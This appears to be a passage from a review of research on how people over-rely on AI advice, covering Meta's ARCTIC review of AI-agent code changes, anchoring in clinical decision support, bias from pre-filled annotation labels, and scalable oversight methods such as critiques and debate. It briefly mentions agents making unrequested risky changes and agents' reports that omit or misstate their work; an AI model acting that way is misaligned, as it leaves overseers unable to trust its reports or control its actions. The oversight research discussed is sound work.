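Maddila and colleagues also describe ARCTIC, a system that Meta built because AI agents were producing more code than people could review line by line. It shows the reviewer what a change was for and where to look, along with the ordinary diff.

ARCTIC first infers the programmer's intent from sources such as the conversation with the AI agent, the agent's plan and the description of the change. It does not use the code, because it later compares the code with the intent. For example, a change might add a five-second limit to a request to another service, and the intent would be to stop the program from freezing when that service fails to respond.

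A model then describes what the code does, without seeing the conversation or the programmer's summary. Another step compares this description with the intent and gives a "drift" score from 0 to 100. The score rises if the agent left out something the programmer wanted or made risky changes that nobody asked for.

A third component, Spotlight, proposes parts of the diff that deserve scrutiny. It checks each proposal, ranks those that pass by severity, and shows the top few with reasons.

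In the delivery example, the drift score could reveal that the agent had left out the express deliveries, if the programmer had asked for them. It might not reveal the double conversion, because "converts the delivery time to hours" accurately describes each new line and matches the request. Spotlight reads the full text of the changed files, so it could detect the double conversion, but it would still not read the late-parcel program.

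Meta tested each component on past changes. Intent prediction scored 0.86 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of real intentions it found with the share of its predictions that were right. Drift scores differed from people's scores by an average of 10 points. Drift scoring worked well for changes that matched the request closely or hardly at all, but it put only about a third of the cases with moderate or significant drift into the right category.

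Spotlight's results were much weaker. Among 208 changes with known problems, at least one of its top five findings was in the right place 9.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for Meta's existing AI reviewer. Someone who read only the parts Spotlight highlighted would therefore usually not see the known problem.

Even these figures leave out some of the errors that matter most. The known problems came from human reviewers' comments, so the figures don't credit Spotlight with finding any problem that people had missed. Meta also removed every problem that a reviewer could not identify from the diff alone, which excludes errors like the one in the late-parcel program.

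The evidence from real use is mostly about the developers who wrote the changes. They approved of 101 of the 112 intent summaries they rated. Developers who saw the drift score reduced it by 5.8 points more in their next version than those who did not. But the developers who saw it had chosen to use the new interface, so they may have been more careful anyway. The result was also borderline, since the reported p-value of 0.026 is one-sided and would be about 0.05 in a two-sided test. The outcome was the drift score itself, and a lower score does not necessarily mean fewer bugs.

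Meta then let some authors approve their own changes without another person reviewing them first. It has traced no defects to these changes, but programmers later reversed 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Maddila and colleagues consider this acceptable for an early system. They do not report how many self-approved changes the 0.33% is based on, so the difference could be due to chance. But authors could approve their own work only when ARCTIC's signals looked good, so one would expect those changes to be reversed less often than average.

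## Timing and placement of advice in clinical decision support

There is little evidence on whether code reviewers should read a machine's comments before or after forming their own view. Medical researchers have tested the question more directly, because software now advises clinicians at many points in their work, such as when they make a diagnosis or write a prescription. A clinician can see the advice before looking at the case, alongside it, after recording a first opinion, or only on request.

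### Anchoring and the search for evidence

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first judgement one meets. Suppose an X-ray shows a broken rib and a small lung tumour, and an AI reports only the rib. A doctor who reads the AI's report first may confirm the break and feel that the job is done. If the doctor sees the X-ray before the report, they have to search the whole image, and so have a better chance of finding the tumour.

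People also anchor on their own opinions. If the AI detects a tumour after the doctor has written "broken rib", the doctor has to reopen the case to benefit from the advice.

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for evidence, an effect reportedly strongest when the system advises that a case is normal. Such advice gives the clinician no particular finding to check.

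Advice that comes before the case can also change how readily a clinician flags something. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that AI can sort scans into groups by expected cancer rate. A radiologist who knows a scan comes from the high-risk group may need less evidence to flag it, the reverse of the low-prevalence effect.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI made suggestions while doctors were still gathering information. A wrong suggestion at that stage could lead a doctor to skip a question that would have revealed evidence against it.

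If advice comes only on request, the doctor searches unaided until they ask for it. But people mostly ask when they are unsure, so a doctor who has overlooked a tumour may not ask.

### Advice shown with the case

In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, each image appeared with a suggested rating, and wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. Moderately experienced radiologists were almost as vulnerable as inexperienced ones, rating 81.3% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong.

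*Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these figures to hospitals. The AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. In a large Swedish trial that the review also describes, AI support raised the share of breast cancers caught by screening from 73.8% to 80.5% without increasing false alarms. Early advice can therefore do more good than harm when it is usually right.

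Two smaller experiments also measured unassisted performance, which the mammogram experiment did not. In an eye-tracking study described in the same review, ten British screening readers judged 60 breast examinations with and without AI. Their median catch rate for cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the result fits the idea that readers search less when the AI finds nothing.

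The other experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers correctly rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. Experience may have protected them better than it protected the mammogram readers because they could inspect the marked blood vessel and see that it was harmless, but the groups are too small to be sure.

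A clinician can also judge an image correctly and then act on wrong advice from an AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* examined trainee radiologists who saw wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. Measuring only the category would have missed these errors.

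*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested software that underlines signs of autism in a child's notes and suggests a diagnosis before the clinician decides. Twenty-one clinicians each reviewed four real cases, two with the software and two without.

| Clinician's training | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
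|---|---|---|
| Not completed | 69% (11 of 16 decisions) | 0% (0 of 4) |
| Completed | 56% (9 of 16) | 67% (4 of 6) |

The 0% comes from only four decisions. Leroy and colleagues report that the effect of a wrong suggestion differed significantly with training, but their analysis treats decisions as independent when the same people made several of them. Clinicians were about as confident when the suggestion was wrong (averaging 1.40 on a scale from 0 to 2) as when it was right (1.31).

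The researchers accidentally left a sentence in one child's notes saying that the child had autism. The software suggested otherwise, and only two of the six clinicians who saw its suggestion made the correct decision. But only three of the six who worked without the software decided correctly, which means much of the failure had causes other than the AI.

### Alerts during prescribing

Alerts in electronic prescribing systems appear once a clinician has entered a medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tested these alerts with 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student worked through nine scenarios, each with a patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient.

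In three scenarios the system gave no alerts, and the students knew it was not checking. In another three it warned about the dangerous medicine. In the remaining three it warned about a safe medicine but not the dangerous one. The researchers had told students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check alerts against a reliable drug reference, which was easy to access in the system.

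| Alerts | Dangerous medicines caught | Safe medicines wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 7% |
| Correct | 92% | 5% |
| Wrong | 22% | 64% |

The fall in the catch rate from 51% to 22% reflects omission errors, in which students took the absence of an alert as a sign that the medicine was safe. This is over-reliance in the strict sense. Students made commission errors when they rejected safe medicines. Neither interruptions nor longer scenarios clearly affected these errors, but students missed about half the dangerous medicines even in short scenarios without alerts, so the short scenarios may have been too hard for a fair test.

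By the break-even formula used earlier for highlighting, a system with these catch rates would help students catch more dangerous medicines overall if it warned of more than about 41% of them. This threshold could be higher in practice, because people who come to trust a reliable system may check even less when it gives no warning.

Someone can open the drug reference and still miss the error. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier human-factors experiments in which some people followed wrong advice after viewing all the information they needed to reject it, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". Their own experiment did not measure this effect, but it does show that some students used the reference well, since many who overrode a false alert explained that the drug information listed no such problem.

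The system also made it slightly easier to obey an alert than to reject it, because students had to give a reason for prescribing the medicine anyway but could remove it without giving one, even when the alert was false.

### Recording an opinion before seeing the advice

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two times for showing AI advice. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each showed any of 33 findings. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and placed a red triangle beside those scoring 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this advice with the X-ray. The other eight saw it after recording their own answers, which they could then revise.

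Radiologists who saw the AI's advice immediately agreed with 71% of its flags, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer first. With so few radiologists, the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (one-sided p = 0.07). The difference came mainly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. For critical findings the gap was smaller (67% and 65%), perhaps because radiologists took more care over them.

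Findings close to the 60% cut-off give a better test of the red triangle's influence, because those just above and just below the cut-off should look very similar.

| When radiologists saw the AI's advice | Reported findings scored 55–59%, no triangle | Reported findings scored 60–65%, with triangle |
|---|---|---|
| With the X-ray | 20% | 48% |
| After answering | 25% | 40% |

The 15-point rise in the second row probably reflects real differences between the findings, since those radiologists gave nearly all their final answers before seeing a triangle. The rise was 13 points larger when the triangle was visible from the start, and those 13 points are the better estimate of anchoring.

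On findings about which experts seldom disagree, radiologists who saw the AI's advice immediately were right 96% of the time when the AI was right and 62% of the time when it was wrong. For those who answered before seeing the advice, the figures were 94% and 66%. If disagreeing with the AI is treated as flagging an error, sensitivity (d′) was about 2 in both groups, while the response criterion (c) was 0.7 with immediate advice and 0.6 with delayed advice. Answering first therefore seems to have made radiologists slightly more willing to disagree with the AI, but no better at telling when it was wrong.

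Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found a larger effect among members of the public. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the meals because it failed to recognise that ingredient. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to request the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions, meaning features that make people think before they decide.

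| Help from the AI | Right ingredient chosen when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient chosen overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 42% |
| Immediate advice | 8% | 56% |
| Advice with a forcing function | 27% | 57% |

Forcing functions reduced over-reliance but did not remove it, since people using them still did much worse on these meals than people who worked without the AI. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than waiting. Fogliato and colleagues cite an earlier study with members of the public in which answering first slightly improved predictions, and another in which it made no difference.

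The order also matters if the AI can see the clinician's answer. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports a 2026 trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and an AI each assessed a case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician went first, compared with 75% for clinicians using their usual resources. Having the AI go first therefore did no obvious harm in this trial, although these averages do not show what happened when the AI was wrong.

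The researchers had instructed the AI to reason independently, but it often repeated the clinician's ideas when it went second. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that in a later analysis of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses matched the AI's in 48% of cases when the AI went second, compared with 3% when it went first. An AI that copies the clinician's mistake will appear to confirm it. For the second opinion to be independent, the system should withhold the clinician's answer until the AI has recorded its own.

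### Advice on request

Letting doctors choose when to consult an AI does not protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions when they wished. For about half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Those who received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning.

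All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so such training does not prevent the problem. Training may still reduce it, but the trial had no untrained group to test this. The trial also had no group that saw the suggestions automatically, so it cannot show whether having to request them made physicians more careful.

Physicians can also gain little from optional advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, some with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but did not test either explanation.

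### Boxes, records and screen position

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, varied how the same advice appeared and whether it would stay on file. Five radiologists judged the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, each at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. In three of the sessions, a simulated AI labelled each X-ray "normal" or "abnormal". It was wrong on 12, with four missed cancers and eight false alarms. The table covers only those 12 X-rays.

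| What radiologists saw or believed | Cancers missed, of those the AI missed | Unneeded scans recommended, where the AI gave a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists recommended fewer unneeded scans when they believed the AI's result would be deleted (p = 0.03), but the drop was about two in 40 decisions. They also missed fewer cancers, though that difference could be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI seems legally safer when a record would show any disagreement. Nobody in the experiment faced a lawsuit, so this pressure could be stronger in a hospital. Deleting the results would make it harder to find out later how often the AI had misled people.

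*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a recommendation that doctors instead record their reasons both when they accept an AI's advice and when they reject it. This would avoid the one-sided burden in the prescribing system, but the review cites no test of whether it helps doctors catch errors.

The box was associated with radiologists overlooking fewer of the cancers the AI had missed (p = 0.04), in roughly four of 20 decisions instead of seven. This is puzzling because the box appeared only on X-rays the AI had labelled abnormal, so never on the cancers it missed. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved effort on the abnormal-labelled X-rays and left radiologists more attention for the rest. Practice could also explain the result, since every radiologist saw the boxes in the last session, when judging the same X-rays for the fourth time. Boxes also helped radiologists recognise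 more of the cancers the AI had correctly flagged, whereas the heat maps in the radiographers' experiment seemed to draw attention away from injuries.

Designers can also make the advice less prominent or have the software give information instead of a recommendation. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review of 74 studies from healthcare and other fields, lists both among the ways to reduce over-reliance. For example, an alert might show that a patient's kidney function is low and that the kidneys clear the drug, instead of advising the doctor not to prescribe it.

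The review's main finding was that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, for example from 20% to about 25%. This measures the harm from bad advice, but not how much either change in presentation would reduce it. The case for moving advice to a less prominent place is therefore weak, and a doctor could also overlook good advice there. Giving information instead of a recommendation has better support from the fact-checking experiments, where quoted evidence did no detectable harm when the AI's verdict was wrong.

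### The cost of forcing a first opinion

In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, about the same as those who did not. Individual times varied so much that a modest difference would be hard to detect. Answering first may have added little time partly because those radiologists often spent little time on the advice once it appeared.

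The radiologists also rarely changed their answers, revising only 70 of 10,560, including about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. They probably should have revised more, since the AI was right on 94% of findings and they were right on about 90%. The experts who scored teaching videos before seeing an AI's scores also tended to keep their own, but that AI made errors more often, and keeping the original score was usually right.

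Radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice found it useful on 17% of X-rays, compared with 36% for those who saw the advice from the start. They also rated the AI lower for speeding up their work (2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2). Fogliato and colleagues attribute the dissatisfaction to having to stop and reconsider a diagnosis that already seemed complete. If a hospital adopts this order, its staff may ignore the tool.

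In the meal experiment, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice. People who enjoy demanding thought gained the most from these designs but trusted and liked them less than immediate advice. Preference is therefore a poor guide to which design helps people catch more errors, but a design that people dislike may not stay in use.

The published averages also imply that forcing functions made people worse at using good advice. When the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with a forcing function. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, this loss roughly cancelled the gain on meals where it was wrong. If the AI were wrong on only 5% of meals and people behaved the same way, overall accuracy would be about 69% with immediate advice and 65% with a forcing function. As with the fact-checking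 explanations, the design with higher overall accuracy would then be the one where people corrected fewer of the AI's errors.

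## Pre-filled answers in annotation and data checking

In AI-assisted annotation, a model proposes a label for a photo or a sentence, or extracts a figure from a document, and a person accepts, flags or corrects it. If the person does nothing, the model's answer stays, whereas reviewers who answer before seeing the AI's advice keep their own answer by default. Developers use the annotated data to train new models and test existing ones, so uncorrected errors can distort both.

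Accepting a pre-filled answer usually takes one click, while correcting it may mean finding and typing the right value. Defaults can influence answers even without AI. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging* (Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues, 2026), three eye specialists marked signs of disease on photographs of the retina. The drawing tool's default brush was 10 pixels wide, and many of the marked spots were exactly that size, although the specialists could have chosen a finer brush.

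### When correcting takes more work than accepting

Suppose a reviewer earns a fixed sum per item. Let q be the chance, in the reviewer's view, that the model's answer is wrong, V the value to the reviewer of catching an error, and E the extra effort of flagging it. The reviewer flags the answer only if

q × V > E

If catching an error is worth two minutes of the reviewer's time, and flagging an answer means spending 30 seconds typing the right value, the reviewer flags only answers that seem more than 25% likely to be wrong. If flagging takes three seconds, the cut-off drops to 2.5%. The owner of the data may lose far more than two minutes because of a wrong label, but the reviewer doesn't bear that loss.

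Vasconcelos and colleagues applied similar reasoning to the effort of checking an answer. Here the effort comes after the reviewer has looked and become suspicious, so it should raise the threshold for flagging.

### Checking company emissions figures

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked each value correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the values themselves, basing the wrong ones on mistakes that language models make on this task. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

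The researchers randomly varied three things. Half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they flagged one as wrong. The first three values were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95, by finishing among the most accurate 10%. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI.

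| Condition or attitude | Errors caught | Good values wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Had to type the right value | Fewer | Fewer |
| First three values all wrong, not all right | No meaningful difference | Slightly more, possibly by chance |
| Bonus for accuracy | No meaningful difference | Slightly more, but too few to matter |
| More sceptical of AI | More | More |

Having to type the right value raised the threshold, as expected. But accuracy was slightly higher with this requirement (68%) than without it (66%). Since four of the seven values were wrong, accuracy could rise only if the false-alarm rate fell by more than four points for every three-point fall in the catch rate. Some people may have looked for the right value and found that the AI already had it. After adjustment for differences between participants, accuracy was about the same with or without the requirement.

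Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the values and another correct the ones the first group flags, so that flagging a value takes the first group no more effort than accepting it. They did not test this. Splitting the work this way should help reviewers catch more errors, but it would probably also bring back some of the false alarms.

The accuracy of the first three values had almost no effect on later answers. Beck and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied more on a system if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses, so the evidence on first impressions is mixed. Three tables may be too few for participants to form an impression, and a participant who overlooked the early errors had no reason to distrust the AI. Every radiologist in the mammogram experiment saw ten correct suggestions first, so that experiment cannot show how much those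 suggestions mattered.

The bonus was probably too small to change behaviour. Someone with an average chance of winning it could expect 7.5 pence, or less than a penny per table. People may also have already been trying their best on a task that was too hard for them.

Sceptical participants were more accurate overall, but perhaps only because they flagged more readily and most of the values were wrong. Flagging readily would be less accurate if errors were rare. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who were favourable to AI, so an ordinary group of crowdworkers may tend to accept too many wrong values.

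Whether participants caught an error depended far more on the kind of error than on anything the researchers varied. They caught 82% of values with wrong digits and about 77% of values copied from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of those that broke the task's rules about which figures count. In one table the AI's value was right, but recognising this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Every group saw AI suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many of these mistakes came from over-reliance rather than the difficulty of the task.

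### How a recommended match changes the evidence people need

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a recommendation can shift a threshold. In the study, 290 members of the public decided whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of which were misleading clues. Benk and Miller modelled this task on a forensic analyst deciding whether evidence matches a suspect. A simulated AI was right 70% of the time.

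One group had no AI, and three groups saw its recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group had the tools but no recommendation. The threshold, c, measures how much evidence people needed before declaring a match. Compared with a baseline of about 1.16, it was 0.19 lower with the recommendation alone, 0.34 lower with the recommendation and an explanation, and 0.21 lower with the recommendation and the tools. With the tools alone it was 0.09 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ reliably among the groups.

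The practical effect depends on sensitivity (d′). If d′ were 1, lowering c from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise the share of true matches people identify from 25% to 37%, and the share of non-matches they wrongly call matches from 5% to 9%. In a forensic laboratory, this change would catch more guilty people but also accuse nearly twice as many innocent ones.

Avoiding this shift took more time. People who had the tools but no recommendation spent 48.5 seconds per decision, while those who saw only a recommendation spent 28.9 seconds.

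Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but similar thresholds. This is weak evidence, since none of the participants were forensic experts. Similar average thresholds also don't show that a recommendation shifts the thresholds of experts and novices equally.

### Labels with no single right answer

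Suggestions can influence people more when several answers are defensible. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 200 quotes from community discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. Five crowdworkers labeled each quote, choosing any that applied from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Some saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels in an unmarked list, in a list marked as AI-generated, or already highlighted on the screen.

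Without suggestions, a majority of the five people chose 40% of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87%, depending on the display. All five people chose 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions, and 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. Without them, the majority labelled four quotes as "Basing decisions on data", making it the least common of three personal motives for getting vaccinated. With a list of suggestions, the majority gave that label to 19, and it tied for second. A health department using the second set of labels might conclude that publishing more statistics would persuade people.

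The experiment had no expert answers to compare the labels with, so these changes do not prove that the suggested labels were worse. Crowdworkers often disagreed when they worked alone, and GPT-4's suggestions may have included themes they had overlooked.

People were more confident with suggestions but no faster. They took about 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, although part of the extra time went into rating the suggestions. Every group failed simple test questions about equally often, so the suggestions do not seem to have made people stop reading.

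### Why agreement no longer shows accuracy

Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign that labels are reliable. This makes sense when people work independently, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. But if they all start from the same pre-filled answers, they can agree because they all accepted the same error.

In an invented example, two annotators answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and model A gets 80 of them right. Working from scratch, each annotator gets 90 right, with mistakes unrelated to each other's or the model's. When model A's answers are filled in, each annotator accepts all 80 right answers and corrects a random half of the 20 wrong ones, so each again gets 90 right. Model B, which also gets 90 right and whose mistakes are unrelated to the others', plays no part in the labelling.

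| Measure | Labels from scratch | Labels pre-filled by model A |
|---|---|---|
| Each annotator's true accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement between the annotators | 82% | 90% |
| Model A's score against one annotator's labels | 74% | 90% |
| Model B's score against the same labels | 82% | 82% |

The annotators are no more accurate with pre-filled answers, but they agree more. Model A's score rises from 74% to 90%, although its true accuracy is 80% in both cases. It now appears better than model B, which is actually more accurate. A new model trained on these labels would also learn ten of model A's mistakes as correct answers.

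In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, the same GPT-4 labels had an F1 score of 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and wrong labels. For Llama, another model, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people had seen its suggestions.

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, had already found that pre-filled labels can favour one program over another. They used two parsers, Turbo and RBG, which work out the grammatical structure of sentences. For each of 360 sentences, one trained student labelled the grammar from scratch and another checked the result, while two more students each corrected one parser's output. The table shows the share of words for which each parser matched the finished labels.

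| How people made the labels | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| By correcting Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| By correcting RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers were about equally good, but each scored higher than the other on labels that had started as its own output. Both scored higher on labels based on the other parser's output than on labels made from scratch, because the parsers shared some mistakes and habits. A test set pre-filled by one model may therefore favour other models like it.

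A fifth student compared the finished labels without knowing where they came from, and usually preferred those made from scratch. The preference was strongest (74% to 85%) where a reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser gave, and fell to 52% to 58% where both parsers gave the same answer. This suggests that comparing two models' answers can help find doubtful labels, although it will miss errors that both models make.

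Every line in this experiment carried a mark that reviewers had to remove or replace, even to approve the existing label. The mark was meant to stop them overlooking the line. They were still biased towards the parsers' answers, so requiring an extra action to accept an answer does not solve the problem by itself.

Professional assessors may also move towards a model's answers. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024), assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology graded how well passages answered search queries, and the researchers used the grades to rank search systems. For individual queries, rankings based on the assessors' grades correlated at 0.62 on average with rankings based on GPT-4o's grades when the assessors had not seen GPT-4o's grades, and at 0.72 when they had.

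The assessors judged different queries in the two conditions, so the rise may have other causes. When the researchers averaged over about 30 queries, the correlation was about the same with visible grades (0.87) as without them (0.89). Pre-filled grades may therefore do little harm when the only aim is to rank many systems.

### Gains in speed and accuracy

Pre-filled labels are popular because they can save a lot of work without making the result worse. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) found that starting from a highly accurate parser's output made grammatical labelling faster and more consistent without reducing its quality. When most suggestions are right, a reviewer has little to correct and the model's errors affect few labels.

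Reviewers can also improve a good model's output. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), people corrected boxes that a model had drawn around objects in street scenes. The model's boxes scored 86.9% for overlap with the correct areas. The corrections raised this to 88.3%, or to 89.0% when the display showed where the model was unsure of a box's position.

In a trial with clinical research staff, labels extracted by an AI made reviewers much faster but improved their accuracy much less. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, had 17 people search medical notes for side effects of cancer treatment and record their severity. Each person reviewed some notes with the AI's labels and others without them.

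The AI's labels cut the median time per note from 428 to 242 seconds, and the odds of fully matching the reference answers rose by 45%, although the true increase could be close to zero. Accuracy on severity did not reliably improve. Of the 14 people whose accuracy differed between the two methods, eight did better with the AI and six did worse.

Agreement on severity, however, rose from between 0.22 and 0.51 to between 0.82 and 0.85, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Anyone who judged the labels by agreement would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

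Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues saw a similar rise in agreement with retinal photographs. When specialists worked alone, the areas that two of them marked overlapped by an average of 16%. When annotators corrected the same AI markings, the overlap was 71%, and they kept over 90% of the spots the AI had marked. The AI's markings may have been accurate, or the annotators may have accepted too many of them. The second group also included two less experienced people and reviewed only 16 images, so the AI may not explain all of the difference.

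*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* compared how long people took to extract data from papers on infectious diseases with and without a model's help. They took an average of 27.5 minutes with the model and 34.5 minutes without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Every answer was right in both conditions, so the trial cannot show whether people would have caught a mistake by the model.

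### Labelling a sample without suggestions

The most direct way to measure the influence of pre-filled labels is to have people label a random sample without seeing them. For *Digital Registrar*, two pathologists labelled 893 cancer reports with a model's answers filled in, and 196 of those reports were also labelled without the answers for comparison. Agreement differed by an average of only 0.015 between the two conditions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

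This suggests that pre-filled answers have little influence on specialists when the right answer is usually written in the document. But an average over many kinds of label could hide a few that the model strongly influenced.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) describes a smaller check in which two annotators labelled the emotions in short texts. Removing the model's labels lowered agreement slightly and increased labelling time by about 50%, so the researchers kept the labels for the remaining 160 texts. The time saving supports that choice, but the higher agreement does not, because people who see the same suggestions tend to agree whether or not the suggestions are right.

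Another option is to hide the model's answer until the person has given their own, as in the experiments with forced first answers. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) labelled what texts revealed about their writers this way. They were then shown labels from the model that they had missed, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian writer who complained that a dish did not look vegetarian. Hiding the model's answer keeps the first labels independent but loses most of the time that pre-filling saves.

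Before language models, clinical researchers faced a similar choice when they copied paper records into databases. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* recommends entering the data twice and comparing the entries, which it describes as far better at reducing errors than checking a single entry by eye. Retyping all the data takes a lot of time, but retyping a sample is often feasible.

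To check a set of 10,000 pre-filled labels, people who have not seen the model's answers might label 200 randomly chosen items. If the model scores 90% against the pre-filled labels for those items and 74% against the new ones, as in the invented example, the gap is too large to be explained by the choice of sample, which could move the 74% by about 6 points either way. But the new labels contain human mistakes, so the 74% understates the model's accuracy. An expert should settle the disagreements, without knowing which answer came from the model, to find the true figure.

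## Critiques, split-up questions and agents' own reports

An expert can settle a disagreement between two labels only by finding the right answer. For a long proof, a large program or a question at the edge of a field, perhaps nobody can do that in a reasonable time without help. Scalable oversight is the effort to supervise models on such work, usually by giving the reviewer an AI to help check it. One model then does the work, and the same model or another shapes what the reviewer sees of it.

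| Form of help | What the AI starts from | What the reviewer sees | How an error can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | A finished output | A list of supposed flaws | The AI misses the real flaw or invents others |
| Debate | Two possible answers | An argument for each | The wrong answer has the more convincing argument |
| Candidate answers | A question | The AI's likeliest answers, with reasons | None of them is right, or the reviewer picks the wrong one |
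| Subtasks | A question | Smaller questions, most of them already answered | The smaller questions miss the point |
| Agent's report | The agent's own work | A short account of it | The account leaves out or misstates what happened |

### Critiques

Someone who cannot find a flaw may still be able to confirm it when a critic points it out. If a critique says that a summary leaves out the only death in a story, the reader can check the story for the death. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

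McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI did the same for code in 2024, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their critic model caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

Filtering does nothing about the flaws a critic overlooks. Developers who started from GPT-4's comments on code found only about 14% of the problems GPT-4 had missed.

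### Debate

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person judges. Researchers hope that a false argument is easier to expose than to defend, which would give the copy arguing for the correct answer an advantage. They often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it.

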